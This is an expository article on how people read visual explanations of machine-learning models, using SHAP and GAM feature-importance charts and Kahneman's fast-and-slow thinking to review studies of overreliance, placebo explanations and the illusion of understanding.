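# Fast and slow thinking in the design of visual model explanations

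## Model explanations and the two kinds of thinking

A model explanation is human-readable information about why a machine-learning model gave a particular output or how the model behaves in general. Many of the models that hospitals, lenders and governments use are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. As a result, developers have trouble finding a model's faults, and people who receive its answers have little basis for accepting or rejecting them. Explanations are supposed to help both groups. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, hoped that explanations would give users "appropriate" trust, which presumably means more trust in a good model and less in a bad one.

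People can trust a model too much or too little, and most research on visual explanations concerns too much trust. Overreliance means following a model's advice when the advice is wrong, as when a doctor accepts a mistaken diagnosis. To measure it, researchers need cases in which they already know that the model errs. Data scientists who inspect a model before release may have no single piece of advice to follow, so for them overreliance means approving a faulty model for use.

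### Three charts and a small sum

Some models work on a table of data, with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them. The usual explanation of such a model is a feature-importance chart, which shows how much each column, or "feature", contributed to a single prediction or to the model's predictions overall. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (November 2026) still described the field as relying heavily on this approach.

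Three displays recur in the studies. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave data scientists all three, for models that predicted whether a person in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The overall importance chart ranks the inputs by how much they mattered across many predictions. The one-input plot has the values of a single input, such as age, along the bottom and the corresponding score up the side, showing the ages at which the score rises or falls. The single-prediction chart shows which inputs raised one person's prediction and which lowered it.

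These charts came from two tools. One fitted a generalised additive model, or GAM, which computes a separate function of each input and adds up the results. Because each function has only one input, software can draw it, and the drawings together amount to the model itself. The other tool was SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced. It starts from a finished model of any kind and divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs, using a rule from game theory. (For images, the counterpart is a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of a picture that most affected the output.)

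With either tool, the single-prediction chart rests on a sum:

$$\text{prediction} = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

The base value $\phi_0$ is the model's average prediction, the one you would expect without knowing anything about the case. Each other $\phi$ is the contribution of one input.

Suppose a model estimates yearly pay in thousands of dollars. It adds 3 for each year of education, 0.8 for each weekly working hour and 0.5 for each year of age, then subtracts 38. The average person in the data has 12 years of education, works 40 hours a week and is 40 years old, so the base value is 36 + 32 + 20 − 38 = 50. For a weighted sum like this one, if the inputs vary independently, Lundberg and Lee's method gives each input a contribution equal to its weight times its difference from the average.

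| Input | This person | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education (years) | 16 | 12 | 3 | +12 |
| Weekly hours | 30 | 40 | 0.8 | −8 |
| Age (years) | 50 | 40 | 0.5 | +5 |

The prediction is 50 + 12 − 8 + 5 = 59, or $59,000. On the chart, education has the longest bar, hours has a shorter bar in the opposite direction, and age has the shortest.

More complex models need an extra step, because the credit can depend on the order in which one learns the inputs. Say the expected prediction stays at 50 if one learns only that a person has a degree, stays at 50 if one learns only that they work long hours, and jumps to 60 once one knows both. Whichever fact comes second gets all 10 points. SHAP averages over every possible order, so each fact gets 5. In general,

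$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out input $i$, and $f(S)$ is the expected prediction when one knows only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $i$. The number of groups doubles with every added input, so in practice software relies on approximations and on shortcuts for particular kinds of model. The best-known implementation, according to *midr* (2025), is the Python library shap.

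A reader can draw false conclusions from the arithmetic even though it is correct. In the degree-and-hours case, the chart shows two equal bars of 5 but doesn't show that neither fact made any difference alone.

The contributions also do not show cause. Lundberg and Lee define a contribution as the change in the model's expected output when the value of an input becomes known. The +12 for education therefore describes the model. It does not mean that four more years of schooling would raise anyone's pay by $12,000, because people with more schooling may differ from others in ways the data did not record.

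Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem. If the table holds education twice, once as years and once as the name of a qualification, and the model splits its weight evenly between the copies, the prediction is still 59. But the chart now shows two education bars of +6, and working hours, at −8, has the longest bar. If the model instead uses only one copy, a calculation that treats the inputs as independent gives that copy +12 and the other 0. A calculation that follows Lundberg and Lee's definition exactly gives each copy +6, because learning either one reveals the other. The reader cannot tell from the finished chart which calculation produced it.

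Charts also don't label faults in the data. Kaur and colleagues planted several faults in a dataset. In one, they replaced the true age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. The model's predictions then spiked at age 38, and a plot showing that spike was an accurate picture of the model. To catch the fault, a reader had to find the spike odd and ask where it came from.

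### Kahneman's account

To explain why people so often fail to ask, explanation researchers turned to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. His book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized dual-process theory, a family of accounts that divide thinking into two kinds. Fast thinking, or System 1, is automatic and takes little effort, as when one sees that a face is angry without deciding to look for anger. Slow thinking, or System 2, is deliberate and effortful, as when one works out 17 × 24. The numbered labels come from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West.

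In *Of 2 Minds*, the book's opening chapter, Kahneman describes fast thinking as a continuous source of impressions and inclinations. Through slow thinking, people usually accept these with little or no change, turning them into beliefs and choices, but occasionally overrule them. Kahneman writes about the two systems as if they were characters, but warns that this is shorthand for kinds of mental activity and explains nothing by itself. Psychologists dispute how cleanly thinking divides in two.

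Slow thinking checks fast thinking only lightly, and this matters most for the study of charts. Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates it with a puzzle by the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The right answer is 5 cents, but almost everyone is first tempted to say 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20. About half of a group of Princeton students (47 of 93) gave the wrong answer, as did 56 per cent at the University of Michigan (164 of 293). Checking the answer takes one addition, which all these students could do, so they evidently gave the answer that came to mind without checking it.

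Three further ideas from Kahneman's work come up whenever researchers try to explain how people read charts.

Cognitive ease is the feeling that information is easy to take in. *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2002), the Nobel lecture on which the 2003 article is based, lists this fluency among the things people register automatically, along with size, distance and similarity. According to Ramos's reader's notes on the book, ease brings illusions of truth, pleasant feelings and reduced vigilance.

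Substitution means answering an easier question in place of a harder one without noticing. In one survey that Kahneman describes, students rated their happiness with life in general and reported how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers were barely related when the happiness question came first (a correlation of 0.12), but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first. Students who had just been asked about dating apparently rated their love lives instead of their lives as a whole. Similarly, people looking at a chart that explains a model may judge whether the ranking looks sensible when they should be judging whether the model is sound.

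People also tend to judge only from what is in view, a habit Kahneman calls "what you see is all there is" in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He describes Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail, and asks whether he is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. People go by Steve's resemblance to a librarian. They ignore the fact that the United States has more than 20 male farmers for every male librarian, which is just as relevant but isn't mentioned in the question. In Kahneman's account, doubt is a product of slow thinking, so it does not arise unprompted in such cases. A person who takes in one reading of a picture has no sense that another was possible.

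Several of Kahneman's demonstrations are visual, so they are easy to apply to charts. People shown a set of lines immediately get an impression of the average length, but need considerable effort to work out the total length. Similarly, a reader of the pay chart above can see at a glance which bar is longest, but has to calculate whether the bars add up to 59. The reader also has to know already what a bar measures.

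Kahneman nevertheless holds that fast thinking is generally very good at what it does and that most intuitive judgements are appropriate. Much of expertise is fast thinking. A chess master can walk past a game and see mate in three moves, and an experienced nurse can notice the subtle signs of coming heart failure, but both needed long practice before they could do this quickly. Slow thinking doesn't guarantee a better decision, since people can spend the extra effort justifying one they have already made. Kahneman also thinks constant self-questioning would be impossibly tedious, so he advises learning which situations tend to produce mistakes and trying harder in those when the stakes are high.

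### How the idea entered explanation design

The idea came into explanation design partly through a remark by a research participant. One data scientist whom Kaur and colleagues watched at work was struggling to read exact quantities from SHAP's single-prediction chart and asked whether the job called for calipers. The participant then brought up "thinking fast and slow" as a concept from user-experience design, saying that the charts were made for fast thinking but "every detail about them requires that I think slow."

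Kaur and colleagues took up the remark in their discussion, under a heading about tools for deliberative reasoning. They had found that data scientists trusted the charts too readily, and they connected this with Kahneman, arguing that charts can encourage quick decisions and that people tend to decide quickly unless something engages System 2. They concluded that designing tools that activate System 2 was an important avenue for future work. They had not built such a tool, and their study, which examined whether data scientists could use existing tools, had no measure that would separate fast thinking from slow.

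Other researchers soon reasoned similarly. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), an overview of the field, applied dual-process theories to explanations in general and stressed that people do not use both kinds of thinking equally in every setting. *Better Together?* (2024), a study of novices deliberating about AI, described its participants as sometimes relying on intuitive rules of thumb when they needed to analyze.

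These writers agree more about the two systems than about what triggers the quick judgement. Kaur and colleagues attribute it to the pictures, which invite a fast decision. Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that feature-importance charts demand slow thinking from the outset, because the reader has to weigh many competing inputs, and that non-experts who find this too much revert to uncritical fast judgement. The participant's remark is consistent with both accounts, since a chart can look simple and be difficult to use. But the accounts suggest different remedies. Slowing the reader down might help if the chart is too easy to accept, but it could make matters worse if the reader is overloaded, in which case a simpler display might do more good.

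The 2020 proposal therefore depends on knowing why people accept charts quickly and what makes them start checking, since in Kahneman's account people need a special reason to make that effort. It also assumes that a designer can supply that reason, even though readers generally feel no need to check.

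## Why pictures and explanations are accepted quickly

Kahneman's ideas together suggest a series of steps that lead a reader to accept an explanation. The reader finds the explanation easy to process and takes that ease as a sign that it is true. They then judge whether the explanation looks sensible instead of whether the model is right, because that is easier. A system that gives reasons also seems more competent than one that gives none. Finally, the reader feels that they understand the model and stops examining it. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

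### Ease and truth

Clear print, simple wording and familiar subjects all increase cognitive ease, which psychologists also call processing fluency. Ease is a reasonable clue to truth because familiar statements are often true, but clear print also makes false statements easier to read.

*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) summarizes earlier work in which pictures helped people understand and remember complicated material, such as how a bicycle pump works. Such pictures can also bring related ideas to mind more easily, and people take that ease as a sign that something is familiar and true. Simplicity may similarly add to people's sense of understanding. *The Flatland Fallacy*, a critique of oversimple thinking in psychology, describes a "folk understanding bias", in which a simplistic explanation leads people to believe that they understand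 something more complex.

It's less clear that people accept model explanations because they are easy to read. A SHAP chart is simple in that it reduces all the interactions between inputs to one bar per input. But the data scientist who wanted calipers did not find it easy, and Karolczak and Stefanowski think that non-experts find such charts exhausting. If they are right, ease cannot be why those readers accept the charts, and designers who deliberately make displays harder to read are addressing the wrong problem.

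### Do pictures persuade by being there?

A stronger popular claim is that a picture persuades even when it adds nothing to the text. It is well known largely because of research on brain scans. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave 156 students three short news articles about invented brain studies, each with a mistake in its reasoning. One article concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar chart and one with no picture. The pictures only repeated what the text said.

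The students then rated from 1 to 4 how far they agreed that the scientific reasoning made sense. Articles with a brain image got the highest ratings. The bar chart had no such effect, which is awkward for anyone who cites the experiment as evidence about charts. (Both pictures did make students think the article was better written.)

In a second experiment, with 128 students, McCabe and Castel compared the brain image with a colourful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. The brain image again had the stronger effect, but only slightly. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which disregards the possibility that the map might have had the stronger effect. In a third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article headed "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". Those who saw a brain image beside it agreed more strongly that brain imaging could work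 as a lie detector. The effect sizes in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40, which are small to medium by the usual standards.

Michael and colleagues wanted to build on this finding but had trouble reproducing it, so they repeated the third experiment ten times, with 1,971 people in all. After pooling their results with the original data, they estimated that a brain image raises agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.14), compared with the original estimate of 0.26. In their two largest experiments, with 529 and 368 people, the differences were close to zero, at 0.04 and −0.05. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, did produce a bias with brain images, but they concluded that it may be limited to certain contexts.

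Tal and Wansink (2014), in *Blinded with science*, reported that seemingly trivial graphs increased people's belief that a drug worked, presumably because people associate graphs with science. Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected instead that the graph had helped people assess how well the drug worked. In their four replications on two crowdsourcing platforms, with 623 people in total, text with a graph persuaded people no more than text alone, and sometimes less. The graph seemed to improve understanding, but the effect was probably very small.

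There is stronger evidence that scientific-sounding words persuade people than that scientific-looking pictures do. Michael and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which people rated bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. In pooled data from the original study and five replications with 797 people, the neuroscience language raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). The Jury Expert's *Looks like science must be true* (2015) describes a comparable result for unproven health supplements such as shark cartilage. Customers found the product descriptions more convincing when they contained terms the customers could not understand, such as "angiogenesis inhibitor".

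Michael and colleagues suggest that the contrast may exist because the lie-detector article was already full of neuroscience, so the picture had little to add. Another possible reason is that a brain image means nothing to readers who don't know where the frontal lobes are. It doesn't help them with the text, so it doesn't create a feeling of ease.

The claim that a picture persuades merely by being present has therefore held up poorly, but this doesn't show that feature-importance charts are harmless. The experiments used pictures chosen to repeat the text, whereas a feature-importance chart is often the only account of the model that a reader gets. It can therefore persuade through what it shows, or what the reader thinks it shows.

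### Judging the explanation instead of the model

Checking whether a model is sound means comparing its answers with the truth over many cases. If people make Kahneman's substitution and judge the explanation instead, their opinion of a model should improve when its explanations look more sensible, even if its accuracy stays the same.

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found half of this pattern. Their participants used a system that classified images and explained each classification. Participants could see how often the system was right, but still significantly underestimated its accuracy when the explanations made little sense to a human.

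A classifier's odd reasons do not change how many of its past answers were right. They could still justify these participants' doubts about how it will do on future pictures, since a classifier that recognizes boats by the water around them may well fail on a boat in a garage.

The more dangerous half of the pattern would be people trusting a bad model because its explanations look sensible, but here the evidence is less favourable to the theory. Papenmeier, in a thesis on truthfulness and accuracy in explanations, found that meaningful explanations could not trick users into trusting a bad classifier, and that accuracy affected their trust more than explanations did. Presumably these users noticed the classifier's mistakes. The result is less reassuring for people who have less chance to notice mistakes, such as a loan officer who learns only years later whether a borrower repaid, or a data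 scientist inspecting a model before release.

People may make a similar substitution when they judge their own understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how it uses short-range radio waves. Once they know how to connect the phone, they may feel that they also understand the mechanism. Similarly, someone who learns that education raises a model's predicted salary might conclude that they know how the model makes predictions.

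### Reasons as a sign of competence

People who can give reasons for a decision often know what they are doing, so it makes some sense to treat a reason as a sign of competence. This becomes a problem when people do so regardless of the reason's content. Researchers test for this with placebo explanations, which are phrased like reasons but convey no information.

The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, which *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes. A researcher asked people at a library copying machine if they could go first. For a small request of five pages, 60 per cent agreed if the researcher gave no reason and 94 per cent agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which adds no information to the request,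 93 per cent agreed.

Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Thirty people with backgrounds in information technology used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app always recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten saw real explanations, which mentioned things like calorie needs and body mass index.

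| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The placebo worked about as well as the real explanation, and slightly more people felt they understood the algorithm after reading a placebo. But the groups are very small, and Eiband and colleagues report no statistical tests. If the explanations made no difference to the choice of lunch, a split at least as uneven as 0 against 4 would still occur about 9 times in 100.

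The placebo also had a little content. It told people that following the recommendation would get them the best result, and the four people in the placebo group who chose salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. They may have believed this promise without thinking that the app had explained itself. In contrast, Papenmeier found that a nonsensical explanation can lower trust. An explanation probably has to sound like a reason to help, and people may tolerate an empty explanation better than an obviously nonsensical one.

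*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports much larger experiments, though the explanations in them did carry information. Across three tasks, 1,626 people worked with an AI whose accuracy was close to their own. In two of the tasks, they decided whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or mostly negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, coloured highlights marked the words or sentences that supported the AI's answer, like a heatmap over text. For logic questions, the explanation was a short written argument.

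The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews. Participants earned extra bonuses only for accuracy above 90 and 95 per cent, so they could not earn them by copying the AI. They also learned after each review whether they had been right. These conditions favour careful reading more than those in most jobs.

People working alone judged beer reviews correctly 82 per cent of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, more often than either people or the AI alone. With added highlights to explain the AI's answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations did not improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

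The flat average hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They became more inclined to agree with the AI in both cases, which is overreliance in the strict sense, even though they could see the AI's confidence.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw its explanation did 5 per cent better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were mostly easy to spot, and that people learned to rely on it less after catching a few. Participants in the book task also reported ignoring the AI most often. Explanations can evidently help readers notice a model's mistakes when they already know the answer and so hardly need an explanation.

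The content of an explanation affects whether people agree with the AI, so the other two tasks don't prove that people treat any explanation as a credential. When the AI was unsure, participants who saw highlights for both possible answers agreed with it less than those who saw highlights only for its preferred answer. If the mere presence of an explanation raised trust, the fuller explanation should have raised it at least as much. Bansal and colleagues describe a review in which the AI highlighted a positive sentence near the start, although the review ended negatively. A reader who saw only that highlight could easily stop there and miss the ending. Kahneman's "what you see is all there is" fits this better than the idea of a credential does, because the highlight changes what the reader sees.

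The trade magazine iStart reported a similar result for longer prose explanations. According to its article *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved evaluators' decisions. Adding a narrative explanation made evaluators more likely to follow the AI without making their decisions better. This again shows that explanations raise agreement, which is now fairly well established, but not how much of the effect comes from simply being given an explanation.

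People also liked some explanations that did not help them. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of participants in Bansal and colleagues' study rated the AI useful when it showed highlights chosen by a human expert, against 57 per cent when it showed only its confidence, but the expert highlights did not significantly improve accuracy. Similarly, people can feel that they understand something when they do not.

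### The feeling of understanding

Most people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. Then they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items and rated their understanding again. After that, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock, and finally read an expert's explanation to compare with their own.

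People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. This illusion of understanding was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so it isn't just a general tendency to boast. Other researchers have since found it in children and in experts.

One proposed cause is that people who can name the visible parts of a thing assume they also know how it works. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) describe how this could apply to SHAP, whose charts name the inputs and give each one a number. A reader who has seen those numbers for a few cases may believe they know how the model treats every case, although the inputs can interact in ways the numbers don't show.

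Chromik and colleagues asked people to imagine lending money through an online platform. A model predicted each borrower's risk of default from only seven facts, fewer than is usual in real lending. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with cells shaded red where a fact raised the predicted risk and blue where it lowered it. Darker shading meant a larger effect. Participants could also bring up more requests, or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

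Forty people did the study on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it alone online. At several points, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the inputs, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the size of each effect and how the inputs interacted.

| Average rating after | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | (skipped) | 4.33 |
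| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations at first raised the online group's ratings of their own understanding. Participants then had to predict the model's output for new borrowers, and on average they got fewer than three of the eight questions right (2.85 with a moderator, 2.66 online), compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. They had learned something, but much less than they thought. After seeing their results, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

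Writing an explanation lowered the ratings only in the moderated group, where 48 per cent of people marked themselves down, compared with 25 per cent online. Asking readers to explain a model back may therefore be a poor remedy for those who rush the exercise. Chromik and colleagues assumed that a moderator would encourage slow thinking and that people alone online would rely more on fast thinking. The moderated group did spend more time on every task, but time is only a rough sign of how people were thinking.

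The study gives stronger evidence that people overrate their understanding of explained models than that explanations cause this. The online group already rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only predictions, and explanations raised that by 0.42. No group took the test without having seen explanations, so it's hard to say how far confidence would have fallen in such a group.

Preliminary results in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI (2021)* suggest that the type of explanation matters. People who saw Shapley explanations wrongly thought they knew what to change to get a different outcome, and they were more confident about applying what they had learned to new cases than their test scores justified. People who saw explanations that displayed the model's own mechanism felt much more able to handle new cases and also handled them much better. Methods that summarize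 a model one prediction at a time may therefore be especially likely to make people overestimate their understanding.

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that a feeling of understanding makes people stop investigating. Nobody has time to look into everything fully, so people need a rough signal that they have done enough, and Nguyen thinks a sense of clarity is that signal. It usually serves them well, because real understanding tends to feel clear and lets people connect and explain things. But something can also produce the feeling without the understanding, and then people stop too early.

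Nguyen is mainly worried about manipulation. One of his examples is the conspiracy theory, which makes a confusing world suddenly seem coherent. Another is the numerical score that an institution uses to measure performance, which makes complicated values easy to compare. A feature-importance chart is similar to the score because it reduces a complicated model to a short, ranked list of numbers. The chart can make the model seem clearer than it is, even if its designer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

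The argument also explains why readers would find the problem hard to notice in themselves. Confusion would make a reader keep looking, but the reader most at risk feels none and would have to doubt a chart just when it seems to need no further thought. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable (2025)* argues that an AI system that wins trust with facile explanations today may lead people to ask it for fewer explanations later.

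There is little direct evidence that people stop checking an explanation once it feels clear. The online participants in Chromik and colleagues' study could explore the explanations for up to ten minutes but spent 3.8 minutes on average, then rated their understanding fairly high. Nguyen's argument would predict this, but people who were paid a fixed sum and wanted to finish would probably do the same. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter would have to vary how clear an explanation feels without changing its content, then count how many further checks people make.

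The evidence is strongest that explanations can make people agree with wrong advice and that people overrate how well they understand an explained model. The evidence for substitution is reasonable but comes mostly from people who trusted a system too little. The effect of placebo explanations needs to be tested in a much larger trial. Such a trial has already tested whether a picture persuades just by being there, and the results mostly did not support the idea. For model explanations, it is still largely a guess how much ease contributes and whether the feeling of understanding is what makes people stop searching.

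## How data scientists read feature-importance charts

Data scientists should be harder to mislead than most of the people in the experiments so far, because their job includes building models and finding faults. Harmanpreet Kaur, a computer scientist, has studied how they use feature-importance charts in three linked projects with different colleagues. The 2020 project was about whether data scientists notice planted faults, the 2024 project was about whether they do better with or without charts, and the 2026 project was about what difference experience makes.

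### Six problems in the income data

For the 2020 project, Kaur and colleagues asked six data scientists at a large technology company what usually goes wrong in their work. They drew six problems from the answers and built them into a task using the census income data. Then they watched 11 data scientists work through it, six with GAM charts and five with SHAP charts. Participants received a printed tutorial and explored the data and charts freely before answering ten questions, six of which pointed towards the problems. The researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing.

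| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Used three different labels for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Kept education in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly hours into bands of 30 | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | Asked if a model of 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
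| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model, given 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, but this overstates how well they did, because the last two problems were not faults in the data and the old-data problem was almost stated in its question. Participants noticed an average of one of the other four problems, or 11 out of a possible 44 across the group. They were still confident, giving average ratings of 5.6 for their understanding of the charts and 5.0 for the reasonableness of the explanations on a scale from 1 to 7.

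The age fault is the easiest to trace from the data to the chart. Suppose a table has 1,000 people, of whom 250 earn more than $50,000. Twenty-five people are 38 years old, and 8 of them (32 per cent) are high earners. If 25 of the other high earners, a tenth of the 250, have their ages changed to 38, the table then has 50 people aged 38, of whom 33 (66 per cent) are high earners. The figures for ages 37 and 39 hardly change. A model trained on this table will give a person about twice the chance of a high income at 38 as at 37 or 39, which appears as a spike at 38 on the one-input plot for age.

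One participant with GAM charts saw the spike and remarked that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence on income, adding, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The spike should have caused concern, and the participant did feel some doubt, but took the chart as an answer to it. The chart showed only that the model had learned the spike.

Another participant did more work but reached the same conclusion. Several tests, including a comparison of averages, agreed with SHAP about age, so this person decided "All's good!" and gave confidence ratings of 7. The tests used the same altered data as the model, so they were bound to agree with it. Counting the people aged 38 would have been a useful check, as would asking whoever prepared the data how they had handled missing ages. Getting people to think harder won't help much if they don't know what to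 check.

The right reader can catch this kind of fault from a chart. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case in data on pneumonia deaths. The paper's GAM gave a raised risk of death to patients with a heart rate between 38 and 125, which covers most healthy people, and its lowest risk to patients with a heart rate of zero. The data had no patients in the normal range. Heart rates were missing for 91 per cent of patients, probably because staff had not written down normal ones, and the dataset listed the missing values as zero. Previous users of the data had not noticed. This fault is easier to spot than unusually high incomes among 38-year-olds, though, because anyone can see that a heart rate of zero is absurd, while the income pattern takes some thought to question.

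Several participants trusted the tools largely because they were public and popular, rather than because of what the charts showed. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two others lost faith in the tools. One of them, the data scientist who had wanted calipers, could not work out how SHAP calculated its values and wanted to go back and check every answer. Confusion made this data scientist want to keep checking, as we would expect from Nguyen's argument about clarity.

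### What the scores mean

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with some experience of machine learning, using the same data, models and charts. The survey took about 44 minutes and paid $20. Among other things, it asked people to describe in their own words what the axes of each chart represented.

For the score axis, a full answer is fairly technical. A GAM that predicts a yes-or-no outcome adds up its scores like this:

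$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that a person earns more than $50,000, $s_0$ is the intercept (a starting value), and $s_j$ is the person's score for input $j$, out of $M$ inputs. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so a score of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. Two bars of equal length can therefore represent quite different changes in probability. If the other inputs put someone's chance at 25 per cent (odds of 1 to 3), a score of 0.7 raises it to 40 per cent (2 to 3), but if they put it at 5 per cent (1 to 19), the same score raises it to just under 10 per cent (2 to 19).

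Very few people could explain this:

| Description of the score axis | Single-prediction chart | One-input plot | Overall importance chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People in the last group often thought the scores were the model's predictions, or the true answers in the data. Those who only repeated the title are harder to judge, because someone hurrying through a long survey might just write "SHAP value". Still, about half of the participants gave an answer that was wrong, not just short. Participants also expected too much of the tools. Some said they would use them to check automatically for social bias, which no such tool could do.

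GAM charts were easier to read than SHAP charts. People who used them answered more of the factual questions correctly, felt surer of their understanding and reported less mental effort. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that easy charts cause careless reading.

If readers don't know what a chart measures, an obvious remedy is to explain it in text beside the chart. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had a language model write a text explanation for each of several kinds of chart, including SHAP charts and heatmaps. They showed the charts to 128 people with and without the text. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and of their trust by 0.26, with the largest gains among those who had seen the fewest such charts. These are self-ratings, however, and the data scientists in the 2020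 project also rated their understanding highly. It would be more useful to know whether readers with the text notice more faults.

### Charts with the wrong labels

In the 2020 survey, Kaur and colleagues showed about half of the participants charts with the input names rearranged. On both the overall importance chart and the single-prediction chart, the inputs that mattered least to the model appeared to matter most. If people trust a model just because it comes with charts, the altered charts should have produced as much trust as the real ones.

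People who saw the spoiled charts were clearly less confident that the model was reasonable, so they must have taken in some of the content. This agrees with the failed attempts to show that a picture persuades merely by being there. But they did not rate the explanations as less reasonable, and they were no more likely to write down a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. They considered the model about as ready for use as people who saw the real charts did. Across the survey, about two-thirds of participants gave ratings above neutral.

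The gap between confidence and readiness for use is troubling, because deployment is the decision that matters. But with about 100 people on each side, the survey could have missed a small difference in the deployment ratings. Many participants also based those ratings on something other than the charts. One said the performance figures seemed good and that, in their experience, a model with such figures was worth trying. That argument has some merit, since both models were right about 90 per cent of the time on test data. But the test data presumably contained the same false ages, so a model could score well by relying on them and then do worse on people whose ages were real.

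Participants could also explain almost any ranking. One person with spoiled charts considered a man's college education, full-time private-sector job and marriage, and decided that the high predicted income "makes actual sense". Another, with real charts, praised the model for scoring widowed people higher because they were more likely to inherit. This looks like substitution. Participants seem to have asked whether they could think of a reason for a result, which is easier than asking whether it is correct, and a knowledgeable person can nearly always think of one.

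Some people did catch the age fault. One wrote, "What the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Another, with only two months of machine learning experience, worried that the spike represented a very specific group of people who would soon grow older, while someone with four years of experience saw no warning signs.

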